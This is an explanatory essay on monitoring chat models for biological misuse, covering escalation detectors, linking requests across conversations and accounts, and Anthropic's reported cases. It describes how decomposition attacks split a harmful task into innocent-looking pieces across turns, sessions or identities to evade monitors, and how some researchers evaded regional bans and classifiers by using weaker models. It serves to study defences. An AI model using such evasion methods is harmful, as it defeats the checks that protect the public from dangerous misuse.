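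BioSafe-Guard, the biology classifier from *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, has no memory of earlier requests, so it can't combine evidence across a conversation. Its developers fine-tuned a language model trained on biomedical papers to distinguish 300 requests for toxin designs from 300 harmless requests about proteins. In a separate test, it blocked 98.9 percent of the 631 harmful requests and only 1 percent of harmless ones. When harmful requests were disguised as legitimate research, it detected 92.0 percent.

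In its multi-turn test of 90 templated conversations, the detector caught 51.1 percent of attacks at the first turn and 97.8 percent by the third. Even a classifier without memory catches more conversations as they continue, because it gets another chance at every turn, so the rise alone doesn't show that the detector becomes more certain as a conversation escalates. A classifier with a constant 51.1 percent chance at each turn would have caught 88 percent by the third. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that the later turns were more explicit than the first.

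A classifier may not need to recognise escalation to score well on test conversations generated from a template. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) used a program to generate 500 escalating conversations from one five-turn pattern, which began with an academic-sounding question and ended with a harmful request copied word for word from an existing collection. A classifier based on word statistics flagged all 500, usually by the second turn, because the template's wording was recognisable. Another caught 96 percent, but mostly at the fifth turn, where the harmful request appeared outright.

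A set of 90 templated conversations may therefore contain little more variety than a handful of real ones. Real users change the subject, misspell words, paste in long passages of their own work and return to earlier questions. A high score on templates shows that a classifier can recognise certain requests when they are split up in certain ways, but not how it would perform against a person who words things differently, or how often it would interrupt a biologist whose questions happen to follow the same order. BioSafe-Guard's training also covered only protein design, a small part of biology.

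### When the benign conversations are real

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of how much the benign conversations matter, in a study of a detector based on gradients. A gradient, which engineers calculate when training a language model, shows how to adjust each of the model's parameters to make a given text more likely. An existing method called GradSafe calculates the gradient for a request followed by the word "Sure", as though the model were about to comply. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so GradSafe scores a new request by how closely its gradient lines up with the average for known harmful ones.

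To apply this to conversations, Sheta and colleagues scored the user's messages in overlapping groups of a fixed number of turns and took the highest score. They also tried scoring all the user's messages as a single text. The attacks were 537 conversations in which people had tried to get harmful material from a model. The benign conversations used for comparison were 183 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about things like cooking, travel and hobbies, and 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

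| Text scored together | Benign conversations | Area under ROC curve | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three turns | Synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| Three turns | Real | 0.76 | 90.9% |
| Whole conversation | Synthetic | 0.98 | 15.3% |
| Whole conversation | Real | 0.74 | 90.7% |

The last column uses the threshold that worked best on the synthetic conversations. A developer who had tested only on those conversations would have expected to stop about one in eleven benign users, but would actually have stopped nine in ten.

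Two differences between the benign sets probably contributed to the drop from 0.98 to 0.76. Real conversations are messier and include role-play, emotional outbursts, technical instructions and political arguments, while the synthetic ones were polished and stayed on topic. The synthetic conversations were also shorter, mostly two turns, while Sheta and colleagues had matched the real ones to the length of the attacks. When a detector reports the highest of several scores, a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high one, so the drop probably reflects length as well as realism. Some of the WildChat conversations also contained text from known attacks. Sheta and colleagues kept them in the benign set because real traffic includes such text, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

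Real conversations are both messier and longer than the synthetic ones, so it hardly matters to a developer which difference hurt performance more. The problem would be harder for a biology service, because most WildChat users weren't discussing pathogens.

The study also found that giving a detector more of the conversation can make it less accurate. Against real conversations, the area under the curve was 0.81 when the detector scored one turn at a time, 0.79 with two turns, 0.76 with three and 0.74 with the whole conversation. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of benign conversations, the detector caught 51 percent of attacks when it scored one turn at a time and 32 percent when it scored the whole conversation. Short windows did better even in conversations of seven turns or more. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which each harmless message pulls the gradient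 away from the harmful direction, so a few suspicious words count for less in a long text.

This seems to result from joining the text together rather than from using history. In a repeat of the experiment on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the whole conversation gave the best result, although at 0.59 it was barely better than chance. THRD did much worse without its history judgement, and the probes of He and colleagues improved with longer memory. Those systems score the history separately or keep a running score, so an innocent opening obscures later turns less.

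The detector did worst on escalation. On 149 successful automated attacks that moved gradually from harmless questions towards a harmful goal, the area under the ROC curve was 0.50 for single turns and 0.31 for groups of three turns. A value below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. It read only the user's messages, and most of the harmful material was in the replies.

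### What a figure from synthetic conversations is worth

Other detectors have had the same trouble with thresholds. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a detector that accumulates risk over a conversation. With its first threshold, chosen on one set of test conversations, it flagged all 120 benign chats in a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats. After recalibration on different data, the same scoring method flagged none of about 1,000 such chats, while a more elaborate version flagged between 12 and 20 percent. A bad threshold can be easy to fix, but developers need to test it on real conversations to discover the problem.

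Programs generated the attacks used to test both TRACE and BioSafe-Guard, so the scores are evidence that the methods can work but a poor guide to the share of real attackers that either system would stop. Estimates of false alarms deserve even more caution. Benign conversations about cooking make a detector look better than it is, but synthetic data can also make one look worse, as the hard negatives in TurnGate's test probably did.

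In the test of *Peak + Accumulation*, the false alarms came from real WildChat conversations that contained role-play, fiction with authority figures, or discussions of what AI can do. Knowing this helps a developer revise the phrases that the detector looks for, whereas a single percentage from synthetic data does not.

Developers have a big advantage over academic researchers because they have access to real user conversations. Anthropic ran its probe and classifier in the background on a month of these conversations before relying on them, and any company could do the same with an escalation detector. It could then report separate false alarm rates for all users and for people who discuss biology at length. Outside researchers can't easily check such figures, because the biology conversations that He and colleagues used are private and scientists have good reasons not to publish what they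 ask a chat model about unfinished work.

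## Can requests spread over several conversations or accounts be connected?

The detectors in the last section all read one conversation at a time. Suppose the bakery customer asks about the flours on Monday, the dough's resting time on Tuesday, and the ovens and the water later in the week, each in a new chat. He ends up with the whole recipe, but each chat contains a single harmless question, so a monitor that reads every chat separately can't detect the combination. He isn't necessarily hiding anything, since many people open a new chat for each new question.

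The provider has to connect the four chats to notice this kind of aggregation. It can do this in several ways, all of which can go wrong.

### What a provider could link

The account is the obvious link, because the provider can look up every conversation under it. The provider may also have a payment card, a network address, the time of each request, and the requests themselves, which it can compare for similarity.

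Any of these links can produce two kinds of error. Splitting treats one person's requests as coming from several people, so the evidence never accumulates. Merging treats several people's requests as coming from one person, so unrelated questions look like parts of a plan.

| Link | How it can split one person | How it can merge several people |
|---|---|---|
| Account | He has one account at work and another at home | A laboratory shares a single login |
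| Payment card | His employer pays for one account and he pays for the other | A university pays for all its students |
| Network address | He asks from home, then from the library | Everyone in the library has the same address |
| Timing | He returns to the project after a month | A class starts its homework at the same hour |
| Similar requests | His project needs answers on unrelated subjects | Thousands of people ask about the same news story |

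Treating one person as several users causes misses, while treating several people as one user causes false alarms, and a provider that reduces one error will often increase the other. If it treated everyone at a network address as one person, it would connect the customer's two accounts, but it would also combine the requests of a whole virology department, which could look alarming together. A company can fail to connect accounts even when it is looking for a particular person. OpenAI found a banned user's second account only after police had named her, according to *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

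### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

Requests are easiest to link when a user keeps to one account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how well a monitor could recognise harmful users from an account's history. They needed questions that would give a malicious user some reason to use a strong, well-guarded model, so they had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidates based on an existing set of multiple-choice questions. They kept those that strong models answered consistently, safety-trained Claude models refused, and weak models got wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

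A program then broke these questions into smaller ones that looked innocent. It did the same to questions from the original set, which models answer freely, and those pieces served as the benign requests. Because both groups are technical, this test is harder than one with benign requests about cooking. When Llama Guard classified the pieces one at a time, its area under the ROC curve was 0.60, not much better than guessing. It reached 0.76 after training on a fifth of the material.

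Brown and colleagues first tried to use a user's history by giving the classifier a rolling window of the most recent requests. The window always held fewer than 100 requests because the classifier can read only so much text. This worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful. But people use chat models for many purposes, and a week of requests about emails and spreadsheets can push the previous week's biology question out of the window.

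Their second design uses a classifier to score how suspicious each request looks by itself, and keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests in a buffer, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the buffer and classifies the user as harmful or not. If it classifies the user as harmful, the system refuses all of that user's requests from then on.

Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the area under the curve rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The fine-tuned Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, which fits their observation that stronger models benefit more from the buffer.

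A large number of benign requests in the history still increased false alarms with every classifier tested. The design of the buffer probably contributes to this. If 2 percent of an honest user's requests look suspicious out of context, he will most likely have none after 10 requests but about eight after 400. The judge will then see those eight at the top of a list of his 30 most suspicious requests, without the other 370. A developer could reduce the problem by giving the judge the total number of requests from which the 30 were selected.

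The simulated histories were sampled from a pool of requests, so they may be less coherent than a real person's project. A coherent project might be easier for a judge to recognise, whether it is harmful or harmless, such as a thesis.

### Linking requests by what they ask

The buffer helps little when the requests come from different accounts. In a later project, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) grouped requests by meaning, regardless of who sent them. Anthropic had already identified one espionage operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, and this monitor is meant to do something similar while the requests are still arriving.

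An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then turns the request into an embedding and adds it to the nearest cluster of similar requests from all users. It keeps a record of the most suspicious requests in each cluster. If their scores add up to more than a threshold, or if the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reviews the collected evidence and decides whether to allow the request. These reviews are rare enough that about 99 percent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

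In the test, Brown and colleagues used exercises from cybersecurity contests as stand-ins for forbidden tasks and divided them among AI agents so that no single conversation contained a whole task. They mixed these conversations with ordinary coding and web traffic, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful part of it.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations stopped |
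|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

Linking the conversations helped in both settings, and the monitor caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The figures in the table don't show this clearly because the false positive rates differ between the two settings.

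At a false positive rate of 1.47 percent, about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations are stopped, which is still more than the 272 harmful conversations.

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, and they encountered both linking errors. Related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so the team made the system compare each request with several clusters. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms, which the team reduced by removing duplicates and showing the judge only the most suspicious examples. The exercise also produced some evidence that linking sessions is useful in itself. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while extra length within a single conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens.

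Requests from one project can cover different subjects, so similarity is a poor way to connect them. If someone planning a bakery asks about ovens and flour allergies, an ordinary embedding would place the oven question closer to a question about pizza than to the one about allergies. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an embedding model to correct for this. Training moves requests from the same harmful project closer together, and uses benign requests only to push harmful ones away. The model can therefore learn to place two requests close together because they serve the same purpose, even if they share no vocabulary.

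TwinGate uses no account data. It blocks a request if even one earlier request, from any user, is close enough to it. It interrupted more than 76 percent of harmful projects that were not in its training data, while blocking fewer than 0.2 percent of benign requests. In a smaller test, requiring three earlier matches instead of one lowered the share of interrupted projects from 77 to 51 percent.

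Merging different customers' requests creates a risk that one customer's morning question about flour will get another's afternoon question about ovens blocked. To limit this, a second embedding model that measures ordinary similarity checks whether a request nearly repeats an earlier one. If so, the system copies its earlier decision. This keeps a popular harmless question from triggering an alarm, but the system can also repeat one mistaken refusal for everyone who asks the same thing. The benign requests in this test came from general collections of chat and instructions, so the low false positive rate is weak evidence of how often the system would wrongly flag virologists' requests.

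### Three customers and one recipe

Better embeddings and larger judges would reduce some of these errors. Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026) that another part of the problem would remain no matter how good the monitor became.

Suppose the recipe for the bakery's rye loaf consists of three facts. A customer with an allergy asks the chat assistant which flours the loaf contains. Another customer asks how long the dough rests, and a third asks how hot the ovens run. They use separate accounts, and the assistant answers all three.

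The three customers might be strangers who learn nothing more, or siblings who write down their three answers together over dinner. The bakery's records of the accounts, wording, times and replies are the same in either case, so a rule that works from those records must make the same decisions in both. If the rule allows all three answers, the bakery serves the strangers but also gives the siblings the recipe, and it can't tell from its records which happened.

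Random choices don't remove this limitation. Sun and colleagues show that it also applies to anything the provider calculates from the records. Embeddings, summaries, suspicion scores, the model's internal activity and the replies themselves would be the same in both versions of the example. Even a monitor with perfect information about what each answer could be used for could not detect whether anyone had combined them.

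In practice, records often differ a little, and a monitor can use those differences. For example, the siblings might share a network address or ask suspiciously well-coordinated questions. The result still helps developers distinguish two problems that look alike. A better model may fix a monitor that fails because it doesn't recognise what a request would contribute, but it won't fix one that fails because the records contain no sign of who shares the answers.

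### The price of refusing without knowing

A bakery that cannot identify the siblings can still protect the recipe by refusing some honest customers. Sun and colleagues worked out the smallest number it would have to refuse. Suppose ten people ask each of the three questions, and in each group nine are honest and one is a sibling. Withholding one fact is enough, but the bakery has to withhold it from all ten people who ask, including nine honest customers. The formula is:

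chance that the siblings succeed = 1 − B ÷ D

B is the average number of honest customers the bakery refuses, and D is the number it would have to refuse to be certain of stopping the siblings, here 9. The chance can't fall below zero. For partial protection, the bakery can decide at random each day whether to withhold the oven temperature from everybody.

| Honest customers refused, out of 27 | Share refused | Chance that the siblings get the recipe |
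|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.27 on average | 1% | 97% |
| 4.5 on average | 17% | 50% |
| 9 | 33% | 0% |

A bakery willing to refuse only 1 percent of these customers gets almost no protection. But if only two honest customers ever asked how long the dough rests, the bakery could protect the whole recipe by never answering that question, while refusing only two honest customers. For biology, this supports restricting narrow details that few legitimate users need and leaving textbook material unrestricted.

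The formula assumes that each person asks once and that the siblings' requests look just like those of honest customers. A monitor that keeps records can do much better when the siblings' requests look different. If the honest questions about ovens nearly always come from the same few cafés that buy bread every week, while the sibling's question comes from a new account, the bakery can answer the cafés and refuse the new account. In the data that Sun and colleagues used, a defence of this kind stopped every attack while denying about 0.8 percent of the honest requests for the same information. When each honest user also arrived through a new account, stopping every attack meant denying 17.5 percent of those requests. Sun and colleagues also prove that the advantage fades if people can keep trying after a refusal, unless new identities or further attempts cost them something.

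A defence that keeps a record of earlier requests also works when the record covers everyone who shares the answers. TurnGate and the buffer both rely on the simplest case, in which one person uses one account. The arrangement with the cafés is harder to accept because it protects the recipe at the expense of newcomers, who in biology would include a student who signed up last week.

### Ten policies under a 1 percent cap

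Sun and colleagues also tested actual defences, using 91 synthetic programming tasks that a service would refuse as a whole but supply in parts. They chose programming because a computer can run the combined code to check that it works. The tasks needed 365 distinct parts. To represent honest users, the team collected 11,393 benign requests for those same parts, each with working code as its answer.

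An acceptable defence could deny no more than 1 percent of the matched requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. These are the results for single attempts on the main test tasks, with thresholds that the team had chosen beforehand on other tasks:

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% |
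| Language model with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect recognition of every part, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knowledge of who shares the answers | 0% | 0% |

None of the ten policies tested, including the one with perfect recognition, both kept within the caps and stopped a useful share of attacks. The last row is a theoretical reference point that no service could reach from its records. On a separate group of unfamiliar tasks, the running summary cut successful attacks to 2.5 percent, but only by denying 64.7 percent of the matched requests.

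Five of the eight scoring methods separated relevant requests from unrelated traffic with an area under the curve of at least 0.97. But the defences that kept within the caps were about as likely to block an honest user's request as an attacker's request for the same thing.

These results look much worse than the earlier ones for TwinGate and for clustering across accounts, largely because the comparison group is different. The earlier tests mixed attacks with general traffic, in which few people wanted the same answers as the attacker. Sun and colleagues also adapted the methods to a common set-up rather than repeating the original experiments. At some other thresholds, TwinGate blocked attacks while denying few matched requests, but it also blocked 43 to 63 percent of unrelated traffic.

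It is unclear how closely biology resembles this test. The tasks were programs, and nobody can check a combined set of biology answers by running it. Models wrote the matched requests, and there is no public data on how many honest users ask for each piece of a dangerous project or how often separate users share answers. If some necessary piece has very few legitimate uses, biology could be easier to protect than these programs. The 1 percent cap is also a choice, and a provider that feared a pandemic might accept denying 22 percent of matched requests. Anthropic made this kind of tradeoff when it barred dual-use biology for Fable 5's general users.

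### Identity and permission

To do better without refusing so many people, a provider needs evidence that isn't in its existing records, or some control over what people can do with the answers.

The most familiar way to connect accounts is to verify users' identities, and OpenAI already asks some users for identification. A reliable check can link accounts held by one person, so the provider doesn't mistake them for separate users. Brown and colleagues noted in their 2025 paper that opening new accounts already takes some effort, and that a provider might build on the checks banks have to make on their customers. Verification would make each additional account require another willing person, but it wouldn't show whether those people are working together.

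Identity checks shut out people who lack a suitable document or have good reasons to stay anonymous. They also attach a name to every question, which may put off someone who wants to ask about an embarrassing infection. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible remedy. In principle, such a credential could let users prove that they have only one account without revealing who they are. The provider could then keep a history for each person without holding a file of names, although it would have more trouble investigating anyone it suspected.

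A biology service could limit certain help to approved projects, as trusted access schemes do for verified users. Guessing whether users are sharing answers would then matter less, because people without approval couldn't get that help directly. This disadvantages independent researchers, small laboratories and students, who may find it hard to prove that they qualify. Approved users can also pass answers on, so Sun and colleagues suggest controlling the use of some outputs as well, for instance by running a program in a closed environment. That suits software better than advice, which anyone can copy.

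### The privacy cost of a long memory

Connecting questions asked months apart would require keeping conversations longer than the 30 days reported for Fable 5. A leak or a court order could then expose much more than biology questions, because people also ask chat models about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and scientists paste in unpublished results. The 30-request buffer holds much less text, but it selects the requests that look worst, so a stolen copy would list named people with their most suspicious-looking questions. Some of these might be innocent, such as a question from a parent whose toddler had just eaten a berry.

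TwinGate doesn't need names because it stores numerical representations of requests along with its past decisions. This is better for privacy, but it means TwinGate doesn't use account information, which is often the best evidence that two requests came from the same person. A provider could also keep a short record of which sensitive details each account has received and delete the conversations themselves. The provider could use this record to check for aggregation, but deleting the conversations would remove context that a user might need to challenge a mistake.

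Longer histories also make false alarms more likely, because honest users accumulate odd questions over time. A retention period should therefore take into account how long a harmful project would plausibly take, and requests that looked harmless could expire sooner. People also need a way to contest a wrong link between conversations or accounts, and OpenAI lets users appeal when it deactivates an account.

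### Sharing between providers

If someone asks one company's model about flours and another's about ovens, each company has only half the record. The companies could connect the halves only by sharing information, which they have begun to do on a small scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement that members of the industry body signed in March 2025. The participants in its pilot are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

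The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Information about threats can include possible attackers. Companies may use this information only for safety and security, which includes improving detection. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of methods for getting past safeguards and have used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use biology prompts. Such sharing can help each company recognise a worrying pattern in its own traffic.

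The arrangement would probably do little about the bakery customer, because the forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, and someone who has asked only acceptable questions has done neither. The companies also don't keep a joint record of users under the arrangement, and one of them would have to suspect him before it had anything to share.

A broader exchange would face legal and practical obstacles. The forum's members are competitors, so it had to design its system to comply with antitrust law and protect trade secrets. The forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties or lawsuits, or if the law on what they may share is unclear. It also warns that too much sharing overwhelms recipients with information they can't use.

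If companies shared suspicions about individuals, wrongly linking one person to another's requests would do more harm. At present, a researcher whom one company misidentifies this way can use a competitor while she appeals. If the companies acted on each other's warnings, she could lose access to all of them and might struggle to find out which one had made the mistake. Companies could limit the harm by checking their own evidence before acting on a warning, setting warnings to expire, and requiring each other to pass on corrections.

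The forum plans to include other AI developers and is exploring how to share information with governments. Even a much larger membership would leave gaps, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider.

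## Can a user's intent be judged from the conversation?

Even if a provider could link every question a person has ever asked, it would still have to judge why the person wants the answers. A rival baker and a customer with an allergy may both ask which flours go into a bakery's house loaf. The bakery can't tell them apart by what they ask, only by whether they later try to bake the loaf.

Wybitul's case for access controls rests on an argument of this kind, which has three steps:

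1. A person who means well and a person who means harm can send the same messages.
2. A monitor that has only the messages must treat those two people alike.
3. So a provider that wants to treat them differently needs evidence from somewhere else.

### Do malicious users write like everyone else?

It is hard to deny that what the first step describes can happen, but a developer also needs to know how often it does. If nearly everyone who meant harm announced it, a monitor could catch the announcements and the remaining cases would hardly matter. Some people certainly do. Users tell chat models things they would never tell a colleague, and OpenAI would have little reason to list signs of malicious intent in its account rules if nobody ever showed any.

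Anthropic argues in the biology section of its September 2026 threat report that open malice often suggests that a user is unsophisticated, because he is doing something dangerous in plain sight. More capable people make their requests look like ordinary research. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, made the same point to the New York Times, saying that users don't announce a wish to kill everybody the way a comic-book villain would (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

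Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 users who discuss a sensitive topic means harm, and that half of those harmful users say so. If a monitor removes everyone who states a harmful aim, about one in 20,000 of the remaining users still means harm. A user's silence about his aims is therefore only weak evidence that he is innocent. If the harmful users who stay silent are also ten times as likely to succeed as those who don't, the monitor has removed only an eleventh of the danger.

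That is still worth doing, since it has almost no effect on honest users. It may also be more useful than those numbers suggest, because unskilled people have the most to learn from a model, and Anthropic originally designed its biology classifiers with novices in mind. But nobody knows what share of offenders reveal their intent. Providers mostly learn of the ones who do, which makes offenders seem more likely to reveal it than they are. Anthropic's published cases have the opposite bias, because the company deliberately chose ones in which the users' aims were hidden or ambiguous.

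A better objection to the first step is that identical text becomes less likely as a conversation grows. Anyone can copy a single question from a student, but it is much harder to fake three months of work on a thesis, with its disappointing data, supervisor's comments and abandoned chapter. A long record should therefore help a monitor recognise someone who is only pretending to do research, though it helps much less with a real scientist whose work also has a harmful use.

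### What follows if the text is the same?

The second step is nearly a matter of logic, and follows the same reasoning as the limit on linking users, where identical records lead to identical decisions. But a model can treat two people alike without refusing both or telling both everything. It can give both the general explanation and leave out the working detail, which is enough for many students. It can also ask what the answer is for. An honest user's reply often makes the answer better, since a nurse and a brewer need different answers to a question about yeast infections. Asking does less for security, because a dishonest user can give the same reply as the nurse.

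The conclusion also needs a small correction. Evidence about a person's situation often appears in conversations, since people paste in grant applications, spreadsheets and letters from their employer. The argument supports the claim that a provider needs facts about who the user is and whom the work is for, whether they come from the conversation or elsewhere, and some way to verify them. The five cases in Anthropic's report show how much such facts can help an investigator.

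### Five cases from Anthropic's investigators

All five cases concern scientists who used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knows of no earlier instance of a private company publishing such evidence about its own platform. It did not name the countries or institutions, and it does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. In each case, someone had bypassed the company's rules on where people may use Claude.

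In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research alters an organism genetically to give it new or stronger properties, and in this case it could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military institute. This combination persuaded Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the requests.

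Investigators then linked the request to a service used by dozens of life scientists at civilian and military institutions. In the following weeks, Claude helped edit write-ups of the same research, and Anthropic inferred from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Requests to edit a manuscript look about as innocent as any, and these were informative only because the investigators already knew about the grant.

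In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how a highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The results could help health agencies detect a dangerous natural strain early, but they could also help someone create a dangerous strain. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they gave limited help, most of it clerical. The wider record linked the researcher to a credible institution, and labels on some data suggested that the group had physical samples of the virus. Anthropic therefore learned a good deal about the researcher's capabilities but very little about their intent.

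In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory that wanted to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The application dealt with how these viruses disable immune defences, knowledge that is equally useful for weakening a virus and for strengthening one. It was explicitly about weakening, and the classifier did not block any of it. The drafting session gave no sign that the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated the account as one person would have attributed all the other customers' questions to the grant writer.

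The last two cases involve venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher compiled an atlas of venom molecules and built software to optimise them, and said the aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. The other researcher redesigned a range of toxins by computer, described the purposes as mostly therapeutic, and asked Claude to keep the identity of some materials vague in quarterly progress reports. That request is worrying, though scientists also hide details from competitors.

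In both cases Anthropic learned from the researchers' own material that a state programme supported the work. For the venom atlas it also had international compliance assessments, which raised concerns about that class of toxin in that location. The classifier let most of this research proceed, as its designers intended. They had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new molecules. Anthropic eventually banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, which it could do without judging either researcher's intent.

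The classifier stopped one of the five, limited another to weak models, and left the other three largely alone. Some news coverage gives a different impression. According to the subtitle of Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, the company blocked five concerning chats, and Volz writes of "potential plots", although Anthropic does not accuse anyone of plotting.

### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", and some with notable dual-use potential. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, CNN, 2026) describes all 35 as potentially concerning, which is a serious misreading.

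Anthropic selected this activity for its link to a hostile state's institutions, and a provider rarely has stronger outside evidence than that. Yet most of the 35 projects (at least 18) were unremarkable. If Anthropic had treated affiliation as proof of bad intent, it would have been wrong at least that many times in one month, and probably more often, since dual-use potential doesn't by itself show malice either. Gounder notes that the company didn't say how many projects fell into the dual-use group, so outsiders can't calculate a better figure.

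### How outside experts read the cases

Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, reviewed the report before its release and told Volz that it contained chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw it in advance and thought its real-world evidence supported fears about bad actors. She warned that AI could let them "hide in plain sight" behind research that seems legitimate.

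Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more cautious. He told Gounder that nobody could determine from the report what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens occur naturally in various parts of the world and make people ill there, so he didn't find it suspicious that scientists study them. He also didn't think a military institute's involvement settled the matter, since the United States military also funds research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops.

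The concealment is probably the best evidence for the alarmed reading. Koblentz agreed that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme. But scientists in a blocked country may hide their location simply because they want the best available tools for their careers, and he thought inferring a secret programme from that would be a leap. Another expert, whom Gounder quotes anonymously, also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers who wanted the same help their American and European colleagues get.

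The published evidence supports Koblentz more than Weber. Weber's description goes beyond anything Anthropic claims, and Klein himself said of the chikungunya research, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Weber could still be right about some of the cases. Before judging, Koblentz would want to look at the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. Outsiders can't check any of these without names. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media complaint that nobody can verify what Anthropic says. For these cases the complaint is fair, even if the company has good reasons for withholding names.

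Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was less concerned with the scientists' intent. He credited Anthropic for catching the attempts and publishing them, but pointed out that it did both voluntarily and that no United States policy requires developers to assess their models for dangers of this kind. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he said the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for high-end national security risks. That need would remain even if all five scientists were developing vaccines.

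### Acting without knowing

Anthropic cut off these users while admitting that it couldn't tell whether their research was legitimate. According to Volz, the company reasoned that missing a malicious project could have severe consequences. Decision theorists would write this as a comparison of expected costs. Refusing is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the user means harm, H is the harm that a refusal would prevent, and C is the cost of refusing an honest user. If H is a million times C, a provider should refuse whenever the probability of malice exceeds about one in a million. It doesn't have to believe that the user is malicious, or even that he is at all likely to be.

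This reasoning is sensible for pandemics, but it can justify almost any refusal. If H is large enough, every student who asks about viruses meets the threshold for refusal, and the provider ends up in the same position as some government agencies that relied on the mosaic theory. The formula is useful only if H is limited to the harm that refusing the particular request would prevent. In the bird flu case, for example, the models mostly did clerical work, so refusing would have prevented much less harm than an engineered pandemic could cause. H should be far larger for a request that would give a skilled group the last piece it needs, and the same tiny probability might then be enough to justify refusing.

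### When the researchers don't know either

The history of the Soviet programme Biopreparat suggests that users may not always know the purpose their work serves. The programme employed thousands of researchers, and its ultimate aim was to create, produce and weaponise biological material. According to Anthropic, most of the researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the overall goal. Ken Alibek, its First Deputy Director before he defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the true purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

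A scientist at Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons agency, could have truthfully told a chat model that she meant no harm. The harmful intent belonged to her superiors, who might never have used the model themselves. For a state programme, then, the user's intent can be the wrong thing to look for, and a monitor would do better to ask what the work makes possible and who will control the results.

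This weakens the case for trusting sincere users, but it shouldn't be a reason to suspect all of them. Almost any scientist could be unwittingly involved in something harmful, so a provider that acted on that possibility alone would have to suspect nearly all of them. The example is more useful as a guide to evidence. An investigator can sometimes establish facts about an institution, such as who funds, oversees and controls the laboratory, without knowing what any individual thinks.

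### What is "I'm a doctor" worth?

Users often mention their profession or purpose without being asked. Such a claim is evidence of honesty only to the extent that honest users make it more often than dishonest ones. If 60 percent of honest users with a sensitive question mention their job, and 60 percent of dishonest users invent one, the claim does not change the odds that a user is honest. Once a model starts giving fuller answers to users who say they are doctors, dishonest users have a reason to say the same, so even a claim that was informative at first loses its value as evidence.

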